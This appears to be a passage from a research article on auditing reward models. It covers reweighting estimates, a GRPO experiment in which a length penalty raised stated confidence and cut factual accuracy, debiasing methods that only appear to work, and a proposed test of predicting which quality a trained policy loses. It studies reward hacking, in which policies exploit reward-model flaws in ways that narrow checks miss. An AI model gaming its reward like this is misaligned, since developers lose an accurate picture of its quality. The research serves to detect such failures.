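*Alignment Tampering* reports a similar difference between the effect of edits and the results of selection. In matched pairs, four outside reward models, including SARM, gave lower average scores to the responses with the keyword "AI". But when these models scored a policy's own responses in best-of-N sampling, the ones with the keyword scored higher, presumably because something else about them made up for it.

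If the auditor knows β, they can also reweight the starting policy's responses by exp(r/β) to estimate any average after training. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this is unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes. In their normally distributed example with the edited score, reweighting 10,000 responses gives about as much information as 1,350 ordinary ones when β = 1, but only as much as three when β = 0.5. At that point the auditor has to train a policy and measure the average from its responses.

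### What happened in real training

Lamparth and colleagues used scores from a Skywork reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the scores and ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
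| How well confidence predicts correctness (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty applied only to length, but factual accuracy fell by 15 points. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the drop. Without the penalty, stated confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the starting policy's level. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Pushing the policy towards short answers may also have hurt accuracy more directly, for example by leaving it less room to work towards an answer.

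They also retested two published ways of removing biases. One adjusts scores so that they no longer rise with length. When they pooled all prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of those four this preference was stronger than the original preference for longer answers. A developer who checked only the pooled correlation would have concluded that the models had stopped responding to length. The other method, the erasure by Fein and colleagues, still improved results for four of the five models.

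### Predicting what a policy will lose

The most demanding check of an audit is whether it can predict which quality will get worse when a policy is trained on the reward model. *reward-lens* proposes this test for its "distortion index", which estimates how poorly a set of tests covers each quality of a response. The developer trains a reward model with one quality deliberately left out of the evaluation and computes the index. They then train a policy on that model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and see whether the predicted quality is the one that declines. The paper's author had not run this experiment by April 2026, and nobody appears to have published it since.

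One reward model wouldn't be enough. With four qualities to choose from, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Over five reward models, each missing a randomly chosen quality, guessing would get at least four right only 1.6% of the time. A stronger version of the experiment would go as follows:

1. The builders train five matched pairs of reward models with the labelling formula above. In each pair, one model's labels depend on all four qualities, and the other's leave one out.
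2. Auditors examine the second model in each pair, along with samples from the starting policies, and write down which quality will decline most. They do this before any policy training.
3. The builders train policies on all ten reward models, from at least two different starting policies and with several random seeds.
4. They measure every quality without using the reward models, for example by looking up each reference. They also track length, confidence and sycophancy, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend.

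The matched models are needed because a quality can decline for reasons unrelated to the omission. In Naboulsi's study, most of the rise in invented citations came before any training on a reward. The comparison should therefore measure how much further a quality falls with the incomplete reward model than with the matched complete one. A developer who can't afford forty or more training runs could start with best-of-N selection, which needs no policy training.

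A prediction can fail even when the verdict is right, because a policy can produce more of something that the score ignores, as the example with length showed. A successful prediction wouldn't show that reading the internals had helped, because the covariance formula also makes predictions, using only sampled responses and their scores. The experiment should therefore compare the audit's predictions with the formula's. The formula is weakest for responses that the starting policy almost never writes, since the sample contains few or none of them. An auditor who has found a feature that would raise the score on such responses can predict a change that the formula misses, so reading the internals has the best chance of helping when optimisation is strong.
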